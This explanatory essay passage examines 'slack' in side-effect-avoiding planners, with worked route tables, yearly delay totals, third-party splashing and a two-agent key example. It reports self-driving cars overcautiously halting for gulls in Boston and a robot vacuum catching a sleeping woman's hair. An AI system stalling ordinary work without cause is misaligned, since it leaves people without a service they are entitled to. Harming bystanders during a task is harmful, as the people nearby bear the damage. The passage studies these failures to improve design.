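The guarantee that comes with slack covers only the loss in task performance. If the partial detour in the three-route room crosses a fragile cable that is missing from the robot's data, the robot could damage the cable and still stay within the permitted loss.

| Route | Steps | Learned penalty | True penalty |
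|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Partial detour | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Full detour | 15 | 0 | 0 |

With no slack, the robot does damage of 20. With a slack of 2, it takes the partial detour, loses the two steps it is allowed, and does damage of 60. With a slack of 5, it does no damage. More slack could never increase the expected damage of a trip if the learned penalties were correct and the planner applied the slack to the total loss, but when the penalties are wrong, a little slack can lead to more damage than no slack.

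Damage can also add up even if every trip stays within its limit. With the original penalties and a slack of 2, the robot does 5 units of damage per trip, or 1,825 over a year of daily trips. The thresholds used by Srivastava and colleagues limit side effects directly, but only as far as the controller predicts them correctly.

An owner can guard against this by comparing the damage before and after the change. Environment shaping already makes this comparison, because it keeps the least damaging arrangement found so far. A robot with slack could likewise go back to its old route if the new one did more damage, but somebody would have to notice the broken cable.

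### When the delay is the harm

A slack of 15 per cent on a job that takes an hour is nine minutes. If the robot does the job every day and uses all of its slack, it takes about 55 extra hours a year. An owner who agreed to nine minutes may never have considered the yearly total.

This is the most time the robot can lose on average, and it may need less. Most of the lost time may not matter to the owner. If the owner waits for the robot on only one day in ten, they lose about five and a half hours. If keeping the rug clean matters less to them than those hours, they should lower the slack, but they could see this only from a yearly limit, not from a limit for each run. A limit of ten hours a year, for example, would allow an average of about 100 seconds per run. The planner could then save time on most days and use it where a minute prevents the most damage, though it would have to predict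 what later runs will need.

Minutes are also a poor measure when there is a deadline. A passenger who would otherwise reach the station five minutes early loses nothing from a five-minute delay, but misses the train if the delay is six minutes. A nine-minute delay could matter far more if the robot is carrying urgently needed medicine. The designers can account for this by giving late arrival a higher task cost and measuring slack in that cost instead of minutes, so that the robot would not miss a deadline to avoid a stain.

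Other people's waiting time is easier to overlook. If a car loses 3 units by slowing down for puddles and ten cars are stuck behind it, all eleven lose 33 units in total, but the slack accounts for only the first car's 3. Counting everyone's delay as part of the task cost would fix this, if the car can estimate how many others it is holding up.

### When somebody else gets wet

In the driving task, the passenger saves time and the pedestrian gets splashed. The pedestrian has no influence on the slack or the penalty for splashing, but the passenger may control both, because in the 2022 method the penalty depends on the user's tolerance. If the passenger considers a splash harmless, its penalty is 0, and even a generous slack won't make the car slow down.

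In some situations, a small sacrifice by one agent can prevent a much larger loss to another, as in an example constructed by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. Two agents each need to make a box in a factory, and there is only one key. The first agent can leave with the key, which prevents the second from finishing, or return it on the way out. Each step takes a point off an agent's score, and the second agent loses 100 points if it fails to finish. The researchers varied how much weight the first agent's objective gave to the second agent's score. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the slack the first agent would need for the same behaviour.

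| What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | 0 |
| Returns the key | −25 | −33 | 1 |
| Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | 9 |

By returning the key, the first agent loses one point and spares the second a loss of 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's loss is enough to make the first return it. If the first agent also lets the second go first, the second loses 8 fewer points and the first loses 8 more, so the total is unchanged. A planner with a slack of 9 would still let the second agent go first, because the planner reduces the other agent's loss as far as the slack allows.

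The experiment assumes that the first agent has information about the second agent's rewards and that the second follows a fixed policy. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to get realistic estimates of what other people value, and that different people's gains and losses may not be on the same scale.

On public roads, the most practical approach may be for a road authority, rather than the passenger, to set the penalty for splashing someone and a minimum slack for avoiding it, much as it sets speed limits. Passengers could still allow more slack.

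### When the task should not come first

Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude safety-critical side effects from their method, which puts the task first. But slack is meant for side effects nobody foresaw, and it is hard to know in advance that those will be mild. According to their survey, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and the problem emerged only once people in Asia were using the machine. Before then, a maker could easily have assumed that the machine would at worst dirty a carpet.

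One attraction of slack is that makers don't have to withdraw a system while they fix it. If they mistake a dangerous fault for a mild one, they may leave a machine in use that they should have recalled. This risk exists even though a robot without slack would have caused the same harm, and slack can only help when the penalties are correct.

Ranking safety strictly above everything else, the natural alternative to slack, would keep a car parked if driving were even slightly more dangerous than staying put. The survey describes a milder case of excessive caution in Boston, where self-driving cars stopped for gulls standing in the street. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can startle the birds by edging forward.

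*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes treating some objectives as constraints that apply in particular situations. The system first discards every action that violates an active constraint, then chooses the best of the rest. Avoiding severe safety risks and protecting third parties may be constraints, while qualities such as conciseness can remain preferences. The paper is about AI systems in general, but slack would fit into the second stage, when the system chooses among the remaining actions.

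Suppose someone is lying on the direct route across the room. The constraint removes that route, so the fastest remaining one is the partial detour, which takes 12 steps. With a slack of 3, the limit is now 15 steps, and the robot takes the full detour to spare the rug. If people were lying on all three routes, the robot would have to stop, however much slack it had.

Adding a constraint that protects people is better than relying on slack alone, but it works only if the robot recognises a person. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea, for example, mistook a woman's hair for dust.
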